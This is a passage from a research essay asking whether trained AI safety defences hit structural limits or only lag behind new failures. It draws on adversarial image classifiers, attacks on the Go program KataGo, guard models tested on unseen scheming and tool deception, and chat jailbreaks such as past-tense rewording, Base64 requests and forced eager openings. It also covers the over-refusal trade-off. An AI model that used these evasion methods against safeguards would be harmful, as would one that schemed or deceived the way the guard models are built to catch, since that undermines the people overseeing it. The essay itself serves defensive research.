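# Do training-based AI safety defences have structural limits, or do they lag behind new failures?

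## The two explanations and what each predicts

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks for a person. Much of what a model learns from its training text could help someone do harm, so developers train models to refuse certain requests, resist manipulation and behave honestly. A training-based defence is any safeguard produced by this training, whether in the main model or in a separate classifier trained to monitor it.

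Users began getting around training-based defences soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Developers trained against the tricks they saw, users found new ones, and the cycle has not stopped. Researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that training leaves gaps that no amount of further training will close. The other is that the failures are new and fixes are arriving about as fast as one would expect in a young field. A developer who thinks training has a limit will want other protections wherever failure could cause serious harm, while one who thinks the field is merely behind will train on more attacks and release the results faster.

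### How developers make a model safe

A developer first pretrains a model, adjusting its weights (billions of internal numbers) until it predicts a vast collection of text well. The pretrained model can continue a document but does not reliably do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) described what became the standard fix. People compared the model's answers, and the researchers turned those preferences into a reward score and trained the model to give higher-scoring answers. Developers now often have another AI model make some of the comparisons, following written principles.

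Refusal training uses the same method. Developers gather requests that the model should decline and reward it for declining them. They also need harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a stalled computer process, or the model will refuse ordinary questions.

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks, ideally ones generated afresh as the model changes. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested this mostly on models that sort text into two classes, such as spam and not spam. Each round added 200 examples attacked against the current model to a pool, then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from both the pool and ordinary data. On several tasks, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Using fresh attacks seems to matter a great deal. *The Attacker Moves Second*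 (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues from a decade of work on image classifiers that only training with attacks optimised inside the training loop has given meaningful robustness, and only against the range of attacks the loop covers.

Developers also train classifiers to screen a model's inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) starts with a written description of harmful and permissible content, from which a language model generates many examples. The developer uses these to train one classifier for inputs and another for outputs, adding a large set of harmless text to reduce false alarms. If a new threat appears, the developer can revise the description and generate more examples. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reduces the computation needed by running the more compute-intensive classifier only on exchanges that a lighter check has flagged. According to the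 International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), most developers combine measures in training, deployment and later monitoring, so that if one fails, the others may still prevent harm.

### How attackers get past a defence

Nasr and colleagues distinguish attacks by whether they go against the developer's wishes or the user's. In a jailbreak, the user gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A universal jailbreak is reusable and works on most harmful requests in a domain. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and gets the agent to act against its user's wishes.

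A static attack is one the attacker fixes in advance, without adjusting it to the defence under test. An adaptive attacker watches how the defence behaves and revises the attack. Researchers can run static tests with little effort from a published list of attacks, but a defence may do well because its developer trained on that list or a very similar one.

An attack's success rate depends on the attack as well as the defence, so even an attack that searches through many prompts only partly measures how robust a defence is. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested a guard model, a classifier that labels text safe or unsafe, against two families of attack. An attack that evolved its prompts by genetic search got past the guard in 3% of attempts. Attacks written by a language model succeeded about 19% of the time, although they typically had 24 candidate prompts for each harmful request,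 compared with 720 for the genetic search.

### What each side claims

A structural limit is a shortfall that more data, effort or time cannot fix while the method stays the same. Research lag is a shortfall that exists because a failure is new, or because nobody has yet developed or deployed a remedy.

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request in plain English but answers when the same request arrives in an unusual encoding. The developer adds examples in that encoding to the safety training. If the model now also refuses requests in encodings that weren't in the training, the original failure was a lag. If it learns to refuse requests in that one encoding only, and every further encoding needs its own examples without end, the method has a limit. This test requires the method to stay the same, because otherwise either explanation can be made to fit any result. For example, a developer who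 fixes the problem by adding an output filter protects users but learns little about what refusal training can do.

Claims of a structural limit vary in strength. The strongest is that no defence can be complete. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Greg Gluch come closest to this view. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports their argument that any safety system with less computing power than the model it guards will have gaps. Goldwasser, Kreuter and colleagues prove that for some models, no efficient input filter exists.

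A narrower claim is that trained defences do not extend beyond the failures in their training data. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) made the classic case for this in *Jailbroken*. They observed that pretraining covers far more than safety training does, so a model has abilities in areas where it never learned to refuse. Its other training objectives, such as following instructions, can also conflict with refusing. They concluded that jailbreaks "may be inherent to existing safety training methods."

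The mildest claim is that trained defences do cover more failures as training broadens, but each further gain requires more computing power or a greater loss of usefulness. Howe and colleagues provide evidence that the computing power required increases, though they leave open whether this trend will last.

On the other side, some think a given failure has no remedy yet but will get one once people have seen it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) built a defence around that idea in *Rapid Response*, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. Others think the remedy exists but is not being used. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI calls security "a choice, not a limit of technology." *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content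 Safety Filters* (2026) also supports this view, since at least one existing filter could detect nearly every jailbreak technique in its tests.

Individual researchers have moved between these positions. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and worked on the study by Howe and colleagues, spent a decade on the subject and, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, was fairly pessimistic about defences until recently. Some of the positions are also compatible. A model may be breakable in principle, while the break that happens this year occurs because its developer never installed a fix.

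### Why a perfect record of breaks settles little

The most familiar argument for a structural limit is that attackers have broken every defence. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that his team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had jailbroken every model it tried. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes universal jailbreaks in every system tested, but notes that finding them is taking more expert time for some models.

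A broken defence shows only that at least one working attack existed on the day of the test. If training has a structural limit, skilled attackers will find such an attack. They will also find one if defences merely lag behind new failures, because they move after the defender and need only one success among an enormous number of possible inputs. Since a break is almost certain under both explanations, observing one does little to favour either. A clean record would not settle the matter either because, as Nasr and colleagues point out, testing cannot prove a defence robust. A tester can report only having tried hard to break it and failed.

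What can separate the explanations is how results change as developers add data, computing power and time.

### Held-out failures

The most direct evidence would come from a held-out test, which uses kinds of failure that the developer deliberately left out of training. For example, a developer could train the same defence three times, on 5, 10 and 20 kinds of attack, and test each version on other kinds left out of its training. The numbers in this table are invented.

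| Invented figures | 5 kinds | 10 kinds | 20 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research lag: attack success on unseen kinds | 60% | 35% | 15% |
| Structural limit: attack success on unseen kinds | 60% | 58% | 61% |
| Growing price: attack success on unseen kinds | 60% | 35% | 15% |
| Growing price: harmless requests refused | 2% | 6% | 18% |

In all of these cases, the success rate of the kinds of attack used in training might fall almost to zero, so a developer's progress against known attacks is weak evidence for either explanation. Under lag, the defence also learns something about attacks in general from each batch of examples, whereas under a structural limit it learns only about the kind of attack in each of the 20 batches. The case in which the defence also refuses more and more harmless requests looks just like lag until someone counts the refusals.

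*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to this experiment on guard models. Commercial guard models have already trained on vast safety datasets, so the team trained its own on data that excluded seven kinds of misbehaviour: jailbreaks, two sorts of deception about software tools, insecure code, scheming, extreme flattery, and attempts to control the user. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that a guard flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations. At that setting, a guard built on a model with 9 billion weights caught 91% of unsafe conversations of familiar kinds and, on average, 39% of the unseen kinds. Among the unseen kinds, it caught 83% of the attempts to control the user and 46% of the jailbreaks, but under 3% of either sort of tool deception and none of the insecure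 code.

The left-hand column of the table shows this result of narrow training. Testing whether breadth helps is harder because some of the seven kinds resemble each other, so adding one to the training data may help the guard catch a similar kind without teaching it anything general. The team therefore compared two arrangements. In the first, they trained a separate guard for each added kind and counted a conversation as caught if it was flagged by any guard that had not trained on its kind. In the second, they trained a single guard on six kinds together and tested it on the seventh. Resemblance between kinds helps both arrangements, so if the single guard does better, the improvement should come from breadth itself.

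It did much better on hidden tool use and scheming, but the two arrangements performed about equally on most kinds. Neither explanation clearly predicts this pattern, and seven kinds are too few to distinguish a plateau from a slow decline. This result is still evidence against the strongest reading of Wei and colleagues' claim, that nothing carries over, and equally against the hope that more varied data will be enough on its own.

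Studies that test only jailbreaks seem to give more support to the lag explanation. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) trained a model to draft an answer and check it before replying, and found that a wider mix of jailbreaks in the training data improved resistance to two methods absent from that data. *AttentionSwitch* (2026), a defence that adjusts a small selection of a model's internal components, benefited little from more varied training. It rejected 96.4% of attacks on average when its only harmful training examples were plainly worded requests, and 96.6% after training on three families of attack.

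The difference probably arises because "unseen" cases can be close to the training data or far from it. Most jailbreaks disguise a harmful request, so a defence that recognises the underlying request has a good start against all of them. A model lying about whether a software tool worked is a different kind of failure. Howe and colleagues saw the effect of distance in a much simpler setting, where they trained classifiers against attack text placed at the end of a message. When they moved that text to a point 90% of the way through, the larger models kept most of their protection, but when they moved it to the front, no model of any size reliably did. A held-out test is therefore informative only if we know how far its cases are from the training data. The same defence may appear to lag behind new failures when tested on nearby cases, but to have a structural limit when tested on distant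 ones.

### Patched failures and the cost of the next break

If defences merely lag behind new failures, a patch should hold against reworked versions of the attack that prompted it. With a structural limit, the same weakness would return in a new form after each patch. Peng and colleagues tested this with six jailbreaking strategies. They took one successful example of each, had a language model write about a thousand imitations per strategy, and trained an input classifier on the results. The success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for new attacks of the same type, and by a factor of more than 15 for altered versions that the classifier had not seen.

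This result supports the lag explanation, with the usual gap between familiar and unfamiliar cases. But the researchers chose the alterations, whereas real attackers would keep making changes until something worked. The experiment therefore shows that a patch can cover nearby variants, but not how long it would remain effective against someone adapting to it.

The effort needed to find a new break measures that more directly. Lag predicts that this effort rises over the years as developers close off the easy routes, and that it stays high when attackers change their approach. A structural limit in coverage predicts that it levels off, because there is always another route about as easy as the last. Any rise in the attacker's effort also has to be compared with the defender's. Howe and colleagues compared the computing power D that a defender uses for adversarial training with the computing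 power A that an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2% of the time. On their charts the relation is roughly A ∝ D^s, where s is the slope of a line on logarithmic scales. At every model size they studied, s was below 1, so doubling D less than doubled A. If s were one half, to take an illustrative value, the defender would have to quadruple D to double A.

### Scale and wrongly refused requests

But in the same charts, the whole line shifts in the defender's favour as models get larger. If that continues, Howe and colleagues note, attacking a large enough model with adversarial training would take more compute than defending it. Without safety training, larger models were only sometimes harder to attack.

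Wei and colleagues did not expect scale to solve the problem, because in their view a bigger model still has aims that conflict with refusing and acquires new abilities that safety training may not cover. The lag explanation fits better if larger models get more protection from the same examples. Feng and colleagues found that larger guard models did catch more unseen failures, but also that a change of method could help as much as a large increase in size. When they added detectors that flag conversations unlike the training data, a guard with 1.5 billion weights matched or beat a plain guard about 20 times its size. This is a reason to be careful about calling a shortfall a "limit" because it shrinks slowly with scale, since another technique may shrink it quickly.

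These measurements need to be read alongside the number of harmless requests that a defence refuses, because refusing everything would bring attack success down to zero. If the problem is lag, better training should lower attack success while wrongful refusals stay flat or fall. If the limit is structural, further cuts in attack success will keep raising wrongful refusals. The evidence so far is mixed. The best classifier that Peng and colleagues trained added very few refusals of ordinary queries. *AttentionSwitch* let through about 98% of benign requests in one test but had an over-refusal rate of 10 to 11% in another, whichever attacks it had trained on.

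In the study by Feng and colleagues, a guard combined with a detector that measures how far a conversation's internal representation lies from the training data caught 45% of unseen failures, up from 39%. It also flagged 98% of harmless conversations in Swahili, because its training data contained none. Adding twenty harmless Swahili examples cut that to 8%, with no loss in the failures caught. The small number of examples needed suggests lag rather than a structural limit, but someone first had to notice that Swahili was the problem, and the researchers did not test whether those examples helped with any other unfamiliar language.

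## Image classifiers and Go programs trained against attacks

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a probability for each label in a fixed list. Researchers have been training image classifiers against attacks for more than a decade, on small public datasets with agreed scoring rules, while developers have been training chat models against jailbreaks for about four years. If this kind of training has a limit, image classifiers are a sensible place to look for it.

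### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make an image-classifying network mislabel a picture by altering its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples. The following year, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that these work because much of what a network does to a picture is close to multiplying pixel values by weights and adding the results, so many tiny changes can have a large total effect. For example, a score might be the sum of 3,072 values, each multiplied by a weight of plus or minus 0.1. If an attacker shifts every value by 0.03 in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by 0.03 × 0.1 × 3,072, or about 9, although no single change is large enough to notice.

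Goodfellow's team also trained networks on pictures altered in this way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned that idea into the method that nearly everyone has used since. Write x for a picture, y for its correct label and θ for the network's weights. The loss L is a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Ordinary training looks for the weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for the weights that make it small after an attacker has changed each picture in the most damaging way:

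min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the attacker's change, S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and E is the average over pictures. The researcher must choose S in advance. The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, such as cats and ships. Each picture has 3,072 colour values between 0 and 255, and S normally contains every change that moves each value by at most 8.

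Nobody can try every change in S, so the training program searches for a bad one:

1. It takes a batch of training pictures and adds a small random change to each.
2. For every colour value, it computes whether an increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the value by 2 in the direction that raises it.
3. If a value has moved more than 8 from the original, the program brings it back to the edge of the allowed range.
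4. After ten rounds of steps 2 and 3, it adjusts the network's weights so that the altered pictures get a higher probability of their correct labels.
5. It takes the next batch and searches again, because the changes that worked against the old weights may not work against the new ones.

Steps 2 and 3 are the "max" in the formula and step 4 is the "min". These settings come from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), which puts the compute for each pass at nine times that of ordinary training.

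If the loss on a picture is small even for the worst change in S, no change in S can make the network mislabel that picture. But the search may miss the worst change. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting the search from 100,000 random points for each of several pictures. The searches ended in different places but with very similar losses, which suggests that searching harder in the same way would have gained little. Under attack, their best CIFAR-10 network still labelled 46% of test pictures correctly, and another network labelled more than 89% of handwritten digits correctly. They concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach."

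### How most published defences failed

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, so many researchers looked for defences that need less, such as detectors for altered pictures or filters that clean them up. Most of these defences failed against attackers who knew about them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes how Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner began by evading ten proposed detectors.

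With Anish Athalye, they then examined nine defences accepted by a leading machine learning conference, and got past seven. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) explains why those seven failed. The standard attacks need to calculate how each pixel affects the loss, which is the gradient in step 2 above. The seven defences made that calculation fail or return something useless, for example by adding random noise or a step through which no gradient can pass. The attacks then stalled, so the defences appeared to work. But the adversarial examples still existed, and the attackers could find them by approximating the missing gradient. Adversarial training was one of the two defences they did not get past.

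Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks before publishing. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke all thirteen of the recent defences they examined, each of which had been published with such tests. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, so the team had to study each defence and adjust the attack by hand, which they argue cannot be automated.

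The three papers broke thirty defences in total, and Carlini later helped to do much the same to a set of language-model defences. Most of the thirty did not rely on adversarial training, however, so we can infer little about its limits from the count.

The thirty cases do show how easily capable researchers overrate their own defences. The field learned to test defences properly only after several years of false successes, so it was also lagging in the ordinary sense.

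### Slow gains on CIFAR-10

Adversarial training has kept improving. The main public ranking, RobustBench, tests each network with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. By 2023 the best CIFAR-10 network classified 71.07% of attacked pictures correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% in 2024. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) surveyed the 98 networks ranked for this test and reported a top score of 75.28%. None of the 98 is more recent than 2024.

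It took about seven years to get from 46% to 75%, and the true gain is probably a little larger, since AutoAttack is stronger than the attack behind the first figure. Much of the improvement came from larger networks and more data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, and the 2024 network trained on 300 million more that an image generator had produced. The last improvement came from *MeanSparse* (2024), a method applied after adversarial training. It flattens small variations in the network's internal signals around their average values, which leaves an attacker less to exploit and barely reduces ordinary accuracy.

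The ranking may have gone two years without a better entry because the method is nearing its limit, or because the people who used to work on CIFAR-10 now work on language models. Nobody can tell which from the ranking alone.

These scores apply only to the set S of changes that the researchers chose. Changing a few pixels a lot, instead of every pixel a little, falls outside S. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten networks from RobustBench against several kinds of change and found failures that the usual single test had missed. The guard models in the held-out test had a similar weakness. After a decade of work, developers still have to decide in advance which attacks to defend against.

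### Why a quarter of the pictures still fail

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2018 that robustness and accuracy can conflict, and built an artificial example in which they must. In the example, a classifier has to tell class A from class B. One strong clue is right 95% of the time, and no small change can reverse it. Thousands of weak clues are each barely better than chance, but together they identify the class almost perfectly. Ordinary training produces a classifier that relies on the weak clues.

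An attacker can reverse all the weak clues with tiny changes. A picture from class A then looks exactly like one of the rare pictures from class B whose strong clue is misleading. A classifier that labels those rare pictures correctly must mislabel the attacked ones. If it mislabels a share e of ordinary pictures, it can correctly label at most a share 19e of attacked pictures, where 19 is the ratio of 95 to 5. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can therefore label at most 19% of attacked pictures correctly. A classifier that uses only the strong clue scores 95% with or without an attack.

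Real networks also lose accuracy on unaltered pictures when they are trained against attacks. Bunzel compared adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, and found that the adversarially trained ones were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. But the size of the conflict in the artificial example depends entirely on how its inventors arranged the clues, and in practice ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack can rise together. When Bartoldson and colleagues moved from a smaller network to their best one, accuracy under attack rose from 71.59% to 73.71% and ordinary accuracy from 93.11% to 93.68%.

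Another proposed cause is a shortage of data. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2018 that, in a simple statistical model, a classifier needs many more examples to become robust than to become accurate. The ratio grows roughly with the square root of the number of input values, which for 3,072 values would be about 55. Training runs on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that accuracy on attacked test pictures peaks partway through training and then falls, apparently because the network has begun to fit the peculiarities of its training pictures. Adding hundreds of millions of generated pictures has helped, so the need for more data is not a structural limit in the sense used here, although it does make robust classifiers more expensive to train.

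Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation of why small changes to a picture can fool a classifier. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was more than 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat. They repeated this many times and measured the number of independent directions in which the resulting pictures varied. For an ordinary network, the pictures varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of one class varied in between 10 and 20. If the region that a network labels "cat" extends in nearly every direction, then any picture of a dog lies close to it, and a small change is enough to make the network label the dog "cat".

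Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions were more robust, as this account predicts. Even the most robust were far from the human figure, and Salvatore and colleagues conclude that nobody will solve the problem without closing that gap. They may be right, but the correlation doesn't show whether smaller regions make a network robust or are only a by-product of robust training. A large remaining gap also doesn't mean that training cannot close it.

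### An estimated ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues came closest to measuring a limit directly. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on datasets of different sizes and qualities, and fitted a formula to the results. For perfect training data it reads:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, but E stays the same however much the developer spends. In terms of accuracy, the fitted curve levels off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10^30 calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced chips. The team's best network used a little over 10^21 calculations.

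Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled their best network. Assuming that people would have labelled all the other pictures correctly, the average human score was 90.46%, almost the same as the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid because the attack had removed any recognisable object or produced a convincing picture of something else. If an attack turns a picture labelled "horse" into a convincing deer, a network that answers "deer" has arguably made no mistake. Without the invalid pictures, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human score to 96.46%.

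The match between the two 90% figures is weaker evidence than it seems. The human score comes from only three researchers, and the attacks were designed to fool the network, so the score does not show how well people would do on pictures designed to fool them. The curve also extends to almost a billion times the computing power that anyone has used. Still, the test does contain invalid pictures, and part of the supposed ceiling comes from marking sensible answers as wrong.

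The estimate of the computing power needed is harder to explain away. It supports the mildest structural claim, that each gain takes more computing power than the last. Bartoldson and colleagues say that progress will need better algorithms and network designs instead of more scale, and their work shows that some such improvement is possible. By balancing network size against data more carefully, they beat the previous record-holder's design by about one point with the same computing power and a network less than a third the size.

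### Superhuman Go programs and a weak opponent

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits per move, and KataGo plays at a superhuman level from about 64 visits.

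Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The new program won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs can beat it. It gets KataGo to build a large loop of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds and captures the loop. KataGo responds too late to prevent this. Human experts have learned this method and used it to beat several top programs.

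The team had also found a simpler attack, which led KataGo to pass at the wrong moment. They stopped it with a fixed rule about when KataGo may pass. They note on their website of example games, *Adversarial policies in Go*, that the loop attack has no such easy patch.

### Three attempts to defend KataGo

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was already in use. From December 2022, KataGo's creator, David Wu, started 0.08% of the program's practice games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions containing loops.

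For the second, the team trained KataGo against the latest attacker until KataGo's results stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself.

The third defence used a different kind of network. KataGo's network was convolutional, so it processed the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that this might be why it misjudged large loops. The team trained a new program from scratch using a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

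In each case they then trained a new attacker against the finished defence. The table gives the attackers' win rates.

| Defence | Earlier attacks | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's total training compute as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 97% | 4,096 | 10% |
| Added loop positions | 0% | 75% | 4,096 | 9% |
| Added loop positions | 0% | 56% | 65,536 | 9% |
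| Nine rounds | low single digits | 59% | 4,096 | 26% |
| Nine rounds | low single digits | 42% | 65,536 | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% | 65,536 | 467% |

The last figure is misleading on its own because the new transformer program had received little training and the attacker's total includes all the computing power used for the original attack. Retraining that attack took less computing power than training the transformer program.

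Each of the three defences did well against the known attack but lost to a new one. Most of the new attacks also used loops, but with a different size or a different arrangement of stones inside, which hardly matters to a human player. This complicates the idea that a defence should at least cover cases close to its training data, because cases that look similar to a person may be very different for the network.

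The defences gave some protection. After the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker from an early version of the original attacker, using none of the attackers from those rounds. It won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096. The training also weakened KataGo's play somewhat. At equal search, the undefended version beat the nine-round version in 66% of games.

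There is no sign that breaking KataGo took more computing power after Wu added more loop positions. The first retrained attack, against the network of May 2023, took about 1,150 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor) on top of the original attack. A year later, after Wu had added many more positions, an attacker starting from that attack needed only about 290 further GPU-days to beat the newest KataGo. The comparison is rough because the two runs used different training schedules, so the fall itself may mean little. But if the defence were catching up, one would expect the GPU-days needed to rise.

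On the other hand, Wu devoted well under 1% of KataGo's practice games to the problem. The nine-round defence was a more serious effort, but its bottleneck was finding attacks, which took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, and they suggest looking for ways to generate attacks with less computing power.

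### What Go adds to the argument

Several explanations that seem plausible for images do not work for Go. The rules determine who has won, so Go has no equivalent of the invalid pictures on CIFAR-10. The attacker can make only legal moves. KataGo is far better than any attacker at ordinary play, so its losses can't be due to a general lack of skill. Playing well need not conflict with being hard to exploit, since a perfect player would do both. The nine-round KataGo therefore lost strength because of how the team trained it.

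One side must have an unbeatable strategy in Go under KataGo's rules, because the game is finite, has no hidden information and, with the usual half-point in the scoring, cannot end in a draw. Computing that strategy is infeasible, but KataGo would not need it to avoid a trap that beginners can learn to see. Any limit must therefore lie in the training method or the network.

Wu's view, in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, falls between the two explanations. He says that the added examples have taught KataGo to evaluate the vast majority of the once-difficult positions correctly, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved." A loop can combine with different numbers of empty points, other groups and repeated captures, and there are too many combinations to cover one by one. A person grasps the principle from a few examples, but KataGo seems to need examples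 of nearly every variation, so an attacker only has to find one that is missing.

That is close to the definition of a structural limit, but it applies to one way of learning from examples, and a better network might learn the principle. Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, mixed convolutional and transformer layers. Starting from positions that already contained a loop, the original attacker beat a purely convolutional network in 70.44% of games and the mixed one in 23.91%. This is a large improvement, but against an attacker that didn't adapt. The pure transformer that Tseng and colleagues built looked even safer, losing 2.5% of its games to the original attacker, but the attacker won 78% after they retrained it.

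KataGo has moved to transformer networks. AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games, reports that they play more strongly and misread complicated fights less often. These are gains in ordinary strength, and KataGo was already very strong when it first lost to the loop attack. Someone will have to train a new attacker against the transformer networks to find out whether they are also harder to exploit.

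## Refusal training in chat models

A chat model that refuses a dangerous request will sometimes answer it after a small change of wording, such as asking how people used to do something instead of asking for instructions. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) tested this on 100 harmful requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 1% of them when asked directly, 57% when given one past-tense version of each, and 88% when the researchers could try 20 versions. Under a second, stricter automatic judge, the 88% fell to 65%.

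A human reader sees at once that both versions are requests for the same thing, much as a Go player sees that two loops pose the same threat. KataGo seemed to need examples of nearly every loop. Chat models may have the same trouble if they have learned what harmful requests usually look like but not what makes them harmful.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues offered two explanations in 2023, when GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 were among the strongest models.

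They called the first one competing objectives. In ordinary use, predicting text and following instructions rarely conflict with refusing, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict. For example, the attacker may tell the model to open its answer with an eager, agreeable phrase. Training rewards following harmless instructions about style, and in the pretraining text a refusal would be very unlikely to follow such a phrase. With an eager opening, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of 32 test requests, compared with 6% when the researchers changed the opening to "Hello!"

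The second explanation, mismatched generalisation, is that pretraining covers much more than safety training does. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64, a code that computers use to send data as plain characters, but its safety training probably contained few or no refusals in Base64. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of requests in Base64. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, because it could not understand most of them.

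The Base64 result is central to Wei and colleagues' argument that scale alone would not help, because the larger model was easier to attack this way. Competing objectives would also remain, because the training formula behind GPT-4's predecessor penalised the model for moving too far from its pretrained version, even during safety training. They suggested that developers might have to teach values from pretraining onwards. They also argued that a safeguard has to be about as capable as the model it protects, since a filter that cannot read Base64 cannot block a request written in it.

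Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and the model refused every role-play attack in the study. It also refused a harmless question in the same format. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the study's 28 attacks still worked.

### Patches and reasoning since 2023

Some of this was still true of models in 2024. OpenAI had made GPT-4o almost immune to an older attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a request, but the model was slightly more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 Turbo to harmful requests rephrased in the past tense.

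Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tested how hard the new problem was to fix. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests and tested it on 50 other requests. They also varied the number of ordinary conversations in the training data.

| Refusals as a share of the training data | Past-tense attack success | Harmless borderline requests refused |
|---|---|---|
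| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples were enough for the model to refuse past-tense requests on subjects that the examples did not cover, which looks like lag rather than a structural limit. However, the first training mixture to stop the attack entirely also made the model refuse 22% of harmless borderline requests. The researchers expect more data to improve this trade-off. They tested only the past tense, so we don't know whether the training would have helped with other rewordings, such as the future tense, which worked on GPT-4o for 61% of requests.

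A bigger change since 2023 is that developers train models to reason about a request before answering. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the method used for its o-series models. The developer gives a model the relevant safety rules, has it use them to reason through requests, and removes the rules from the record of each exchange. Training on these records teaches a model to recall and apply the rules unprompted. Further training rewards it when its reasoning leads to a good answer.

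One of OpenAI's examples bears on the argument about scale, because the ability that makes an attack possible also lets the model recognise it. Wei and colleagues had noted that GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. They guessed that GPT-5 might manage it, which would give attackers another method. In OpenAI's example, the model o1 decodes a ROT13 request, works out that the user wants help evading the police, and refuses.

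OpenAI chose that example, but there is broader evidence. The company reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless requests. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested o-series models on 35 known jailbreaks and scored the worst tenth of the answers to each request. The scores rose almost steadily as the models spent more computation on reasoning. However, the attacks were fixed in advance, and Wei and colleagues had a different kind of scale in mind. They also blamed "existing" training methods, and these models were trained with a different method.

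Reasoning models can still be made to give harmful answers. Rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense worked on o1-preview for 78% of them, although its answers were often less useful to an attacker. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, studied six small models that had learned safety reasoning from larger ones. When they asked for eight answers to each harmful request, many of the requests that had first produced a harmful answer got a safe one more than half the time. When a model gave a harmful answer, its internal state was also closer to that of the same model before this training.

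Attack success fell by about 28% to 35% on three benchmarks when the answer least like the old model's was chosen from eight candidates. This selection also lowered scores by 8% on a mathematics test and 11% on a general knowledge test. The training seems to have added a new way of answering without removing the old one.

### Shallow safety training

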